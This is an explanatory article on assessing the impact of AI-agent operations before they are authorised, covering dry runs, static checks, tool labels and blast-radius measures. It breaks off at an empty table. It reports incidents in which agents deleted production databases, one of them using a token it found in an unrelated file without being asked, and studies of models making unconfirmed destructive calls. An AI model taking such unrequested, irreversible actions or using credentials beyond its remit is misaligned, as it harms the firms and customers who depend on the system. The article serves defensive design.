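# Assessing the impact of AI-proposed operations before they are authorised

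## What has to be known before an operation is authorised

Impact assessment before authorisation means estimating what a change to a computer system will do, including its side effects, before approving it. Engineers have done this since at least the 1970s for changes that people wrote and other people reviewed. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, now write changes too, such as shell commands, database migrations, infrastructure edits and purchases. Most of these take effect as soon as they run.

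### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which the live system that customers depend on uses. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

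Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage disk on which the hosting company Railway keeps a customer's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the API token it needed (a string that a program presents in place of a password) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it in a single request containing the command volumeDelete and the volume's identifier. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

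The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, who were his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

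Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the backups differently. The deletion had cascaded to them and made them look unavailable in the interface, and Railway also held "disaster backups" at another site. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Three days later, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database* that both sides described the data as restored.

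The two accounts also conflict over the token. Crane wrote that Railway tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect gave full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, tied to one workspace or to one project and even one environment, and says that the one used here had the widest scope available. Crane therefore seems to have been wrong about environments and projects but right about operations, since none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists can allow adding a domain without also allowing deleting a volume. Only a sign-in route meant for third-party apps offers permissions that fine. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice obvious.

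After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the answer as a confession. In it, the agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume was shared across environments. A language model generates such a reply afterwards from the conversation so far, and the reply can be fluent and contrite whether or not it matches the computation that led to the request. A session log could confirm parts of the reply, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but not that it had guessed. The firm evidence is the request itself, which Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce in the same form.

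### From proposal to execution

That request was the *operation*, a concrete action that changes the state of a system. Its *scope* is the set of things someone means it to change, which in this case was at most a staging volume. Everything else it changed was a *side effect*, including the production data, the missing bookings, and the new customers whom the payment service kept billing although the restored database no longer contained them. The *blast radius* is everything the operation could affect, directly or through dependencies, if it goes wrong, so it also includes whatever happened to survive.

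*Reversibility* is how fully and how quickly someone can restore the earlier state. Here it was a matter of degree and depended on how the volume was deleted. A user who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the same deletion through the API took effect immediately and had no undo. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API. The offsite copies made the loss reversible, but recovery took until the Monday, and the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday could not be undone.

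*Authorisation* is the decision, by a person, a rule or a program, that lets a proposed operation run. In this case, a program authorised the deletion. Abdelwahab describes an interface where a caller authenticates and calls a command, which then runs. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and went ahead. Such a check establishes what the holder of a token may do, but not what will happen when the operation runs.

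In an orderly process, the agent first writes out the exact operation it proposes, including the targets, and stops. An assessor, which may be a tool, a model or a person, estimates the effects. A person or program then decides whether to run the operation, refuse it, or send it back for more facts or a narrower version. The system executes the operation only after that decision. A gate is a check that can halt this process. Railway already had something like this for people using its dashboard, where edits collect in a reviewable list and take effect only when the user presses deploy. At PocketOS, the proposal and the execution were one act, with only the token check between them. The order also matters because an assessment applies only to the operation the assessor looked at, on the system as it then stood, so it is out of date if the agent later rewrites the command or someone else changes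 the database.

The assessor has to say what will change, how bad that would be, and how sure it is. People tend to conflate these questions, though an assessor may be able to answer one and not the others. Anyone with Railway's manual could have read the PocketOS request and predicted the change almost perfectly, since the request would delete the volume with the given identifier. But the identifier was a string of letters and digits, and nothing in the request showed whether it belonged to staging or production. The harm depended on the *system context*, the facts about the live system, including which application was reading from the volume and where the usable backups were. Conversely, an assessor can know that any error in the payments table would be ruinous but be unable to tell whether a given query touches it. The harm can also remain uncertain after the operation has run. Crane writes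 that more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

### Expected harm

There is a standard way of putting the three answers together. Let *o* be the operation and *S* the set of states that the system might be in, as far as the assessor knows. *P(s)* is the probability that the assessor gives to state *s*, and *L(o, s)* is the loss that the operation would cause if *s* is the true state. The expected harm is

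$$H(o) = \sum_{s \in S} P(s)\, L(o, s)$$

To fill in *L*, the assessor works out what the operation changes in each state and assigns a cost to that change. The uncertainty is in *P*. The following calculation uses invented figures for a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

| State of the system | Probability | Loss if the deletion runs | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume serves staging only | 0.95 | $100 | $95 |
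| Volume serves production, usable backup elsewhere | 0.04 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Volume serves production, no usable backup | 0.01 | $500,000 | $5,000 |

The total is $5,295, and about 94 per cent of it comes from a state that the assessor considers very unlikely. An assessor that reports only the most likely state would put the harm at $100. Assuming that a deletion will stay inside staging has the same effect, because it sets the first probability to one and drops the other rows.

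Now suppose the assessor spends a few seconds looking up which environment the volume belongs to. If it is staging, the expected harm falls to $100. If it is production, the remaining probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected harm rises to $104,000. Either result makes the decision easy. Much of the value of assessment lies in such quick lookups, which a single overall risk score tends to hide. Reversibility affects the losses, so a reliable 48-hour undo would reduce the loss in the third row to roughly that in the second.

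The formula leaves out any state that nobody has listed. By Crane's account, nobody at PocketOS knew that a token made for web domains could delete a volume. They did not know about the offsite backups either, so omissions can make the estimate too high as well as too low. Averaging also treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a modest certain loss. A small company has good reason to reject that, and may also want a ceiling on the worst credible loss. Finally, refusing an operation can cause harm too. Blocking a security fix leaves the vulnerability open, so whoever decides has to weigh the expected harm of the operation against its benefit and the alternatives.

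### Where the practice comes from

The practice of analysing a change's consequences before making it developed in software maintenance, where an edit to one part of a program often breaks another. *Ripple effect analysis of software maintenance* (Yau, Collofello and MacGregor, 1978) is an early paper on the problem. By 1993 the term "impact analysis" covered so many activities that Arnold and Bohner, in *Impact Analysis*, could find no agreed definition. They defined it as working out what has to be modified to make a change, or what the change may lead to. They wrote that the analysis takes place before or during the change, and that it normally alters only the analyst's understanding.

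Their scheme is still a good description of the work. An engineer names the objects that the change will touch first, which form the starting impact set. A tool or a person then follows the dependencies outwards to get an estimated impact set. Once the change is done, the engineer can compare the estimate with the actual impact set, the objects that really had to be modified. Researchers now usually express this comparison as precision and recall. One of their examples is a compiler that works out the smallest set of program units it must recompile after an edit.

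Arnold and Bohner also quote a rival definition, in which impact analysis is the evaluation of a change's risks, including its effects on effort and schedule. The older literature was therefore already divided over whether the job was to find what changes or to judge how much it matters. Arnold and Bohner define a side effect as an error or other undesirable behaviour, but someone deciding whether to authorise an operation wants to know about any change outside the scope, before knowing whether it is harmful. Their material was also largely source code and documents, which don't change while an analyst reads them, whereas a live database can change during the analysis.

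The practice became a duty in US government systems. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires an organisation to analyse a change's potential security and privacy impacts before implementing it (control CM-4). Control CM-3 requires reviewers to consider that analysis explicitly when they approve or disapprove the change. An enhancement, CM-4(1), requires the analysis to take place in a separate test environment. Open Security Architecture lists this enhancement under the high baseline, the set of controls for systems where a failure would do the most damage. NIST published the current revision in 2020, and its minor release of August 2025 did not change CM-4.

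The catalogue is written for people working at human speed. Staff with the right skills read design documents and operating procedures, and a change advisory board meets at intervals that the organisation sets. Even so, organisations do not apply the full procedure to every change. CMS's *Security Impact Analysis (SIA)*, guidance from the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, exempts changes that an organisation's configuration management plan expressly excludes. Organisations decide in advance which classes of change to exempt, and this works as long as they choose the right classes.

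### When an AI writes the operation

The most obvious difference is volume. If a company's agents propose a thousand state-changing operations a day and a careful human check takes two minutes, the checks would take more than 33 hours a day. If one operation in ten thousand is seriously harmful, reviewers would see one about every ten days, among roughly ten thousand harmless ones. These numbers are made up, but with any realistic numbers a change advisory board could not keep up, so either a machine does most of the assessing or most operations go unassessed.

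Speed removes a safeguard that people seldom recognise, which is the time to catch a mistake. A person typing a destructive command may hesitate, or a colleague may see it happening, but nine seconds is too short for anyone to notice. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and can make things worse by trying to fix it. This is a hosting company's impression, given without figures, and the company has an interest in how readers divide the blame. But it matches how PocketOS lost its data, which happened during an attempt to fix something else.

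The most important difference is probably that an agent proposing an operation may not have checked its own assumptions. People also confuse staging with production, but an engineer who asks a colleague to approve a deletion has usually looked at what will be deleted, and the colleague can ask about it. An agent's explanation of its command comes from the same model that wrote the command. If the model has mistaken production for staging, the explanation will describe a harmless staging deletion, and an assessor that relies on it will make the same mistake. This still happens with newer models. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running the later Claude Opus 5 had taken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Two incidents can't establish how often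 this happens, since nobody has published how many such operations agents complete without trouble. They do show that the assessor needs a source of facts other than the agent's own account.

Engineers can try to obtain those facts, or manage without them, in five ways. The first is to calculate the change, using either the tool that would carry out the operation or a program that reads the command to work out from fixed rules which objects would be affected. The second is to rehearse the change by running the real operation on a copy of the system and observing the result. The third is to have a language model predict the system's next state from a description of its present state and the proposed step. The fourth is to have a second model judge whether the proposal is safe to run, often without forecasting the outcome in any detail. The fifth, which relies on as little foresight as possible,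 is to restrict what an agent can reach and make its effects easy to undo, so that a wrong operation does little harm even if nobody predicted it.

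## Dry runs, plans and static checks

The software that carries out an operation already contains the rules that determine what the operation does. In a *dry run*, the software works through those rules and stops before it changes anything. In a *static check*, a separate program reads the proposed command and applies some of the rules without running the command.

These checks are fast. A static check on a shell command can take a few milliseconds, so a company could check every operation its agents propose, even at a thousand a day, which would swamp a human reviewer. The same command on the same system also gets the same result each time, and an engineer can trace why a rule blocked it.

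The strongest argument for calculating an operation's impact from the system's own records is that the result does not depend on the agent's explanation or on a second model's judgement. A second language model might accept the first one's mistake or make its own, but the wording of a request cannot change the result of a lookup.

### Terraform plans

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks, databases and other infrastructure. An engineer or an agent edits text files that describe the infrastructure they want, and Terraform works out a plan of the changes needed. It also records the objects it manages in a "state". The plan draws on three sources: the configuration in the text files, the last recorded state, and the live objects at the cloud provider.

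HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes how Terraform creates a plan by default. Terraform first reads the live objects and updates its record of them to include any changes made by hand, such as a resized server. It then compares the configuration with the record and notes the differences. Finally, it proposes actions that should make the live objects match the configuration.

Those actions can be hard for a reviewer to guess from the edit alone. In the example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes one text value, a secret key, on an object that generates a random name. The plan's summary shows one object to add, none to change and one to destroy, because Terraform cannot update that value in place and has to delete the object and create a new one. Losing a random name does no harm, but if the object were a database server, the same two actions could destroy the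 data on it.

Terraform can also write the plan in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. The plan lists the actions for each change and the values before and after, and in the example above it also includes a reason, "replace_because_cannot_update". A company could therefore build a gate that sends any plan containing a deletion to a person and lets the rest run.

An engineer can save the plan to a file and have Terraform perform only the changes in that file, so the approved changes are the ones that run even if the agent has since edited the configuration. Terraform does not prompt for approval when it applies a saved plan, so someone has to approve the plan after it is saved and before it is applied. The file also holds passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, so whoever assesses the plan can read them.

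Some values do not exist until the change has happened. Terraform marks these "known after apply". For the new server in the tutorial, they include whether it will have a public internet address, so a reviewer cannot tell from this plan whether the server will be exposed to the internet.

Two shortcuts can make a Terraform plan less reliable. Users can save time by having Terraform skip reading live objects, but HashiCorp warns that it then ignores changes made outside Terraform and may produce an incomplete or incorrect plan. Users can also limit the plan to chosen objects and their dependencies. HashiCorp advises against this for routine work because differences between Terraform's record and the live system can go undetected.

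Even a full plan covers only what the configuration manages. If someone has manually installed a billing program that reads from a server, the plan to delete that server will not list the program. Finding it requires a map of dependencies. The live system may also change after Terraform makes the plan, so HashiCorp recommends rechecking the final plan before applying it.

### Kubernetes dry runs

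Kubernetes runs applications across a group of machines. Changes go through its API server, which checks each request and stores the resulting object. Separate programs called controllers watch the stored objects and do the actual work, such as starting or stopping copies of an application.

A server-side dry run sends the request to the real API server with one extra parameter. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, the request goes through every stage except storage. The server checks the sender's permission, fills in default values, merges a partial edit with the existing object, and checks that the result has the right fields. It also runs the admission controllers, plug-ins that can alter or reject a request. An organisation might use one to add a memory limit to every application. The server then returns either the error it would have raised or the object it would have stored, including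 any defaults and changes made by admission controllers that were not in the request.

The admission stage created a difficulty because a plug-in can change something while checking a request. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, lists built-in plug-ins that might do so, including the one for resource quotas. Organisations can also add webhooks, which are outside programs that the API server calls during the check. *KEP-576* specifies that the server should refuse any dry run that would involve a webhook without dry-run support. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes the same rule for administrators, as a requirement that every admission controller declare that it has no side effects during a dry run. The rule blocks some previews to keep the rest harmless. It works only if the declarations are true, because the API server cannot inspect what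 an outside program does.

Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent allowed to preview a deletion is also allowed to carry it out. A company that wants an agent to preview changes but not make them needs an intermediary, such as a separate program that holds the permission, performs the dry run and returns the result to the agent.

As with Terraform, some values are missing or provisional. The server generates new unique identifiers, timestamps and some network addresses for each request, so those in the preview will probably differ from the real ones.

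The largest gap in a dry run is that it does not show what happens after the server stores an object. Knative runs on Kubernetes, and its documentation page *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* lists the steps that a dry run omits. Controllers do not act, no copies of the application start, nothing contacts external systems, and the server does not test whether the application would become ready to take traffic. Suppose an agent proposes to cut a payment service from ten running copies to none. The dry run succeeds and returns an object with the number of copies set to zero, but it does not show that customers would be unable to pay. A successful dry run shows that the sender has permission and that the request is valid, but it may show little else.

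### Previewing a database change in a transaction

Databases allow a fuller preview because they can run the real statement and then discard the result. A *transaction* is a group of statements whose changes the database keeps or discards as a unit. To preview a deletion, the assessor opens a transaction, runs the deletion, reads the counts it needs, and rolls the transaction back. The preview uses the live data, and other users normally do not see the changes.

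Suppose an agent at a car rental firm has the task of removing about 40 test accounts. It proposes to delete every customer whose email address contains "test". With invented figures, the preview in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, might go like this:

| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Open a transaction and count the bookings | 61,300 |
| Delete the matching customers | DELETE 1240 |
| Count the bookings again | 57,425 |
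| Roll back | Both tables as before |

The deletion matched 1,240 rows, 31 times as many as the task called for. The agent's pattern also matches real customers, such as anyone called Testa or anyone who writes from a company with "contest" in its name. The mistake is easy to spot only because the assessor had an expected number of rows to compare with. PostgreSQL can also list the deleted rows if the statement includes a RETURNING clause, so a reviewer could look at the names.

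The firm has set up its bookings table so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's bookings, which database engineers call a cascade. The second count shows that deleting the 1,240 customers would also delete 3,875 bookings. A plain query for customers with "test" in their address would have returned the customers but not their bookings.

A preview can itself cause part of the harm that the assessor is trying to avoid, even if it is rolled back. Suppose the customers table also has a trigger, a small program that the database runs automatically when a row changes. For each deleted customer, this one sends a web request asking the payment company to close the customer's account. The trigger fires during the preview and sends 1,240 requests. The rollback then restores all 5,115 rows, but the payment company still closes the accounts.

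PostgreSQL's developers have long been aware of this risk. The database's *EXPLAIN* command shows how it plans to carry out a statement, but with the ANALYZE option, the command also executes the statement. The manual page distributed by Arch Linux warns that side effects then happen as usual, and advises users to run the command inside a transaction and roll it back to protect their data. In May 2020, contributors to the pgsql-hackers mailing list discussed a setting that could turn ANALYZE on by default. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, objected that someone might forget about the setting and destroy data. He added that automatic rollback would not change his mind, because it cannot reverse every side effect of a query.

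A careful assessor would therefore first look up the table's cascades and triggers, which doesn't alter any data. If no trigger reaches outside the database, the transaction is a good preview. Otherwise, ordinary read queries can count the matching customers and their bookings without firing the trigger. Read queries also disrupt a busy system less, because a previewed deletion locks the 1,240 rows until the rollback, and any other program trying to change them has to wait.

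### Checking commands and edits without running them

Many shell commands have no dry-run mode and no rollback. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested how many faulty commands and file edits a static check can still stop. Althoubi distinguishes a clean failure, where the agent receives an error and can try again, from a silent failure, where the action has the wrong effect but raises no error. Silent failures are worse because nothing prompts anyone to repair the damage.

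The first experiment used 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid and came from tldr, a volunteer-maintained collection of example commands. Althoubi made the rest by introducing one of four errors into valid commands, with 1,986 examples of each: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an unsupported long option (like --verbose), or an unsupported short option (like -v).

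The verifier was a program with no language model. It checked the command's syntax with the shell's own parser, which can do this without executing anything, and checked whether the named program existed. It then compared each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it could not extract a list, it let the command through.

These checks caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and raised no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from valid options that the extraction had missed. Once the verifier had read a tool's help text, a check took a median of 2.55 milliseconds.

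The two checks that made no errors owe much of that result to the design of the test. They caught half of the invalid commands because Althoubi had made half of them with exactly the faults these checks look for. The paper describes the tests that confirmed each fault as independent of the verifier, but it names the same parser and program lookup for both, so the checks could hardly miss. A simpler reason to trust them is that the shell will not run a complete command that its parser rejects. Althoubi acknowledges exceptions, since the parser also rejects unfinished fragments of valid commands and the program lookup does not find user-defined shortcuts.

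The false-alarm rate is better evidence, because people wrote the valid commands. False alarms would also matter more in practice than in the test, where four out of five commands were invalid. If one command in a hundred were invalid, 10,000 commands would produce about 96 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

A verifier can reduce false alarms by abstaining when its evidence is weak. Althoubi had it abstain on options with one dash and several letters, because help text often doesn't make clear whether such a string is one option or several. False alarms fell to 7.0 per cent. The catch rate stayed at 95.8 per cent, but it could not have fallen, because none of the damaged commands contained an invalid option of that form. If a real agent invented one, the verifier would let it through. For actual use, Althoubi recommends blocking only commands that fail the syntax or program check and giving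 a warning for doubtful options, so that a gap in the help text never stops a valid command.

Most of the faults in this experiment would have produced an error message anyway. The second experiment studied file-editing mistakes that produce no error message. It used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi decided the correct result of each edit in advance, expressed the edit in several formats, and then moved or reindented the code in the original file to imitate a file that had changed since the agent read it.

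| How the edit identifies its target | Correct in changed files | Silent failures in changed files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact text of the code to replace | 17.6% | 0% |
| The same, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Standard patch file with surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Closest similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When the code had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and the code has moved down by one line, the editing program overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the edit quotes the code to be replaced, the program either finds that code or stops. Identifying a function by name was also risky, because even in unchanged files 12.7 per cent of those edits changed a different function with the same name.

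Edits that quote the code can still fail silently. Silent failures with exact-text matching rose from zero to 2.0 per cent when the program took the first match it found. With similar-text matching, 39.3 per cent of edits that changed two places at once failed silently. Althoubi's method, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit if the quoted text is too short or could match in more than one place. It accepts an inexact match only if the match is very close and clearly better than the next best. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51 per cent of the single-place edits in changed files, against 98 per cent for similar-text matching. The lower completion rate is worth accepting if an agent can easily reread the file and try again.

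The same idea applies to the deletion at PocketOS. Althoubi points out that a check has nothing to compare if an action identifies its target only by an opaque handle, a code that identifies an object without describing it. Railway's volume identifier was such a handle. If the interface had also required the environment's name, the agent would probably have written "staging", and the mismatch would have made the request fail before anything was deleted.

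Althoubi's checks establish that an action is well formed and affects the target the agent intended, but not whether the action is wise. An agent that deliberately chose to delete the production database could write a flawless command to do it. It is also unclear how many real mistakes the checks would stop, because the 42 commands and nine edits tested from a Claude model were all valid, and all the faulty examples were artificial.

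### Labels that declare what a tool does

A parser can confirm that a command is valid, but not what it does. One remedy is for tool authors to declare their tools' effects. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets them mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent (calling it twice leaves the same result as calling it once). A gate could then let read-only calls through and hold destructive ones for approval.

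Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office with a more detailed version of these labels and trained small language models in it. A "pure" tool only computes something from its inputs, a "read" tool looks at data, and a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later. A "destructive" tool does something irreversible, which includes sending an email, because the recipients will have read it. Each tool also declares which records it reads and writes.

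With these declarations, a program can replay an agent's calls and check them against three rules. The user must confirm every destructive call before it runs. The agent must not repeat a write if that would duplicate the effect, such as by sending an email twice, and it must read a record before changing it.

The training worked well on familiar tools. Before training, the main model, Qwen3-4B, completed 53 per cent of the office tasks and made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks. After training, it completed 99 per cent and made none.

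Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the models in an online shop with tools that had not appeared in training. The untrained model made seven unconfirmed destructive calls, such as paying for or refunding an order, in 547 tasks. After training on the researchers' standard data, it completed 83 per cent of the tasks, up from 74, but made 24 unconfirmed destructive calls.

The researchers attribute this to the model having tied the habit of asking for confirmation to the names of the office tools. During that training it saw names and descriptions but not the effect labels. In another version, they added the labels to the descriptions and varied the tool names in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls fell only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Training the model to decline requests that no available tool could serve increased unconfirmed calls to 64.

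Three other small models showed the same pattern, making one or two unconfirmed calls before training and 45, 6 and 39 after it. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the untrained versions completed at most 14 per cent of the shop tasks and so had fewer chances to do damage. All the models had at most four billion parameters. The leading models are far larger and may generalise better.

For now, these results favour enforcing the labels in a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Such a gate can hold a destructive call to an unfamiliar tool the first time the agent tries it, without any training. However, the gate relies on labels that may be false, since anyone who publishes a harmful tool can label it read-only. Under the protocol's specification, developers should not base security decisions on the labels. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 registered tools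 by Trofimov and Novikov, who found that labels are common but too coarse to describe what a call does. For example, a tool that runs any database query can look up one customer's record or delete every record, so the gate has to examine the query itself.

A gate of this kind also has to cover every route to the system. If an agent can send its own request with a token it has found, as the agent at PocketOS did, it can bypass the gate even when the official deletion tool is correctly labelled.

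## Blast radius and measures of side effects

A Terraform plan or a rolled-back deletion shows what an operation changes directly. An assessor needs a dependency map to find out what else it would affect.

### Following the dependency graph

Engineers call this map a *dependency graph*. Each node is a component, such as a database, a service or a scheduled job, and an edge runs from one component to another if the second relies on the first. A change can spread to every component at the end of some path from the changed one. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which applies such graphs to networks of AI agents, calls these components the node's descendants:

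$$D(v) = \{\,u \in V : \text{a directed path runs from } v \text{ to } u\,\}$$

Here *v* is the changed component and *V* is the set of all components in the graph. A program finds *D(v)* by listing the components that rely on *v* directly, then the components that rely on those, and so on until it finds no new ones. This takes a fraction of a second even for thousands of components.

Suppose an AI agent at a car rental firm proposes renaming a column in the customer database, which would break seven other components.

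| Component | Relies on | Marked as affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bookings service | Customer database | Yes |
| Website | Bookings service | Yes |
| Mobile app | Bookings service | Yes |
| Reminder emails | Bookings service | Yes |
| Nightly export | Customer database (edge missing) | No |
| Invoicing | Nightly export | No |
| Revenue report | Invoicing | No |

An employee wrote the nightly export by hand and never recorded that it reads from the customer database. The graph contains the export, the invoicing program, the revenue report and the edges between them. But it lacks the edge from the database to the export, so no path leads from the database to any of the three.

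Two measures describe the result. *Precision* is the share of the marked components that the change really affects, and *recall* is the share of the really affected components that the assessor marked:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of components correctly marked as affected, *FP* is the number wrongly marked, and *FN* is the number of affected components left out. The firm's graph has a precision of 4/4 (100 per cent) and a recall of 4/7 (57 per cent).

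A reviewer who checks the list would find all four entries correct and might well trust it. Anyone can test precision by checking the entries, but to test recall, they need to know about components that are not on the list. An assessor could guarantee full recall by marking every component, which Musco (2018) dismisses as complete but meaningless. If the firm had 40 components, a list of all 40 would include the seven that matter and have a precision of 17.5 per cent.

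Dependency graphs can lack edges. Terraform's resource graph has the same gaps as its plans, and a graph built from a week of network traffic will miss a quarterly job that didn't run that week.

### Weighing the components

A list of descendants gives a minor slowdown in one service the same standing as the collapse of another. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, add weights for likelihood and importance. Their system, GuardedAct, handles repairs that a language model proposes for a failing application, such as restarting a service. It scores the blast radius of an operation *o* on a service *v* as

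$$B(o) = \sum_{u \in N_d(v)} w(u)\, p(u \mid o)$$

The sum runs over the services *u* within *d* steps of *v* in the dependency graph. The weight *w(u)* is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p(u | o)* is the estimated probability that operation *o* would degrade the service. Cai and colleagues set *d* to three because effects further away made up less than 2 per cent of the total in a pilot study.

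This is close to the expected harm *H(o)* from the first section, with traffic in place of cost. At the car rental firm, using traffic understates the harm. Suppose the website has a weight of 1, the bookings service 0.8, the mobile app 0.6 and the reminder emails 0.1, and each has an even chance of breaking. The score is 1.25. Adding the missing edge brings in three more components, all certain to break. Because they run only once a night, they have a weight of perhaps 0.01 each, so the score rises only to 1.28, although the firm can no longer send invoices. For an operation that could stop invoicing, the owner of each component would have to set its weight by what a failure costs.

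The probabilities come from a simulation on a simplified copy of the application. GuardedAct counts a service as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50 per cent longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. It sets *p* to the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. A service that is certain to fail for six seconds therefore gets the same value, 0.1, as one with a 10 per cent chance of failing for the whole minute, although the risks are very different.

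To decide whether an operation may run without a person, GuardedAct combines the blast radius with a reversibility score *r* between 0 and 1:

$$RC(o) = 1 - \frac{B(o)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r(o))$$

The operation runs if *RC* is at least 0.6. *B*<sub>max</sub> is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs for the same incident, so the decision depends on what else the model proposed. A restart has an *r* of 0.1. If its blast radius is 0.4 and the largest among the other candidates is 1.0, its *RC* is 0.64 and it runs. If the restart is the only candidate, its *RC* is 0.1 and it goes to a person, even though its effects are the same.

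Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network, with 100 trials of each of five kinds of injected fault. The language model's unchecked repairs degraded 25.6 per cent of the services that had been healthy, compared with 5.2 per cent under GuardedAct. The blast-radius score accounts for only part of this reduction, because limiting the model to five types of repair, without simulation, lowered the figure to 14.2 per cent, and GuardedAct also sent 35 per cent of repairs to people. The method assumes a complete dependency graph, which is much easier to obtain for a demonstration application than for a company's live system.

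### The blast radius of a credential

People also speak of the blast radius of a credential, such as an API token. They mean everything its permissions allow, whether or not anyone has proposed it. If *A(c)* is the set of operations that credential *c* permits, then

$$BR(c) = \bigcup_{o \in A(c)} BR(o)$$

At PocketOS, the operation's blast radius was one volume, its backups and whatever relied on them. The token's blast radius also included every other volume it could have been used to delete.

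*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines the maximal blast radius of a principal, meaning a person or program that acts with a given set of permissions. Each resource has a damage weight between 0 and 1, and each principal has a budget that its actions use up. The maximal blast radius is the set of resources that the principal's permissions cover and whose weight fits within its remaining budget. An agent that delegates work to a helper can pass on only part of its permissions and budget, so the helper's blast radius is never larger than the agent's.

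This definition requires a list of permissions but no forecast, so it is much easier to apply than a dependency graph. However, it covers only the resources a principal can touch directly. For example, the PocketOS token gave no access to the rental firms' front desks, but the staff there still lost a Saturday's bookings.

A credential's blast radius is most useful before an agent starts work, when nobody knows which operations the agent will propose. A company can shrink it by narrowing the credential's permissions. The blast radius does not help in deciding whether to authorise a particular operation, because a request to list all volumes and a request to delete one would get the same assessment if they used the same token.

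### How accurate the estimates are

*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) reports the best-known test of human forecasts, which followed a commercial project at the telecoms company Ericsson for four years. Before each of two releases, the developers predicted which classes (units of program code) they would have to change to meet each new requirement. The predictions were part of their normal work, and the project used them to estimate costs. Lindvall and Sandahl then compared the predictions with the developers' actual edits.

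Jönsson and Lindvall (2005), in a textbook chapter called *Impact Analysis*, give the counts for a system of 136 classes:

| | Changed | Did not change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 |

Precision was 100 per cent and recall was 32 per cent, the same pattern as in the car rental example but worse. For individual requirements, the developers changed between one and seven times as many classes as they had predicted. The precision figure also slightly overstates their accuracy, because some of the classes they predicted for one requirement changed as a result of a different one.

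Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers were unaware of their own strengths and weaknesses in predicting change. A reviewer therefore can't correct for underprediction by asking how confident the developer is. Someone with records of past forecasts could, for instance, assume that the real number of changes will be about three times the number predicted. That would improve the cost estimate but would not identify the other 64 classes.

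The study is relevant to authorisation because experienced developers working on their own system made errors that went almost entirely in one direction. But it covers one project in the 1990s, which is thin evidence about developers in general, and choosing which code to edit is a different task from predicting what a command will disrupt.

Programs that predict changes in code have not done better. For *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026) collected 263 bug fixes from 22 open-source Java projects. Three experienced programmers labelled each changed piece of code as either part of the fix itself or a necessary consequence of it, and set unrelated edits aside. An automated assessor had to predict the 1,327 consequences from the bug report and the fix.

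The assessor, katIA, first lists the code that directly uses the changed code or that the changed code uses. A language model then removes entries from the list and adds others. A second version uses three model calls, one to gather evidence, one to revise the list, and one to format it. The scores are averages over the bug fixes.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
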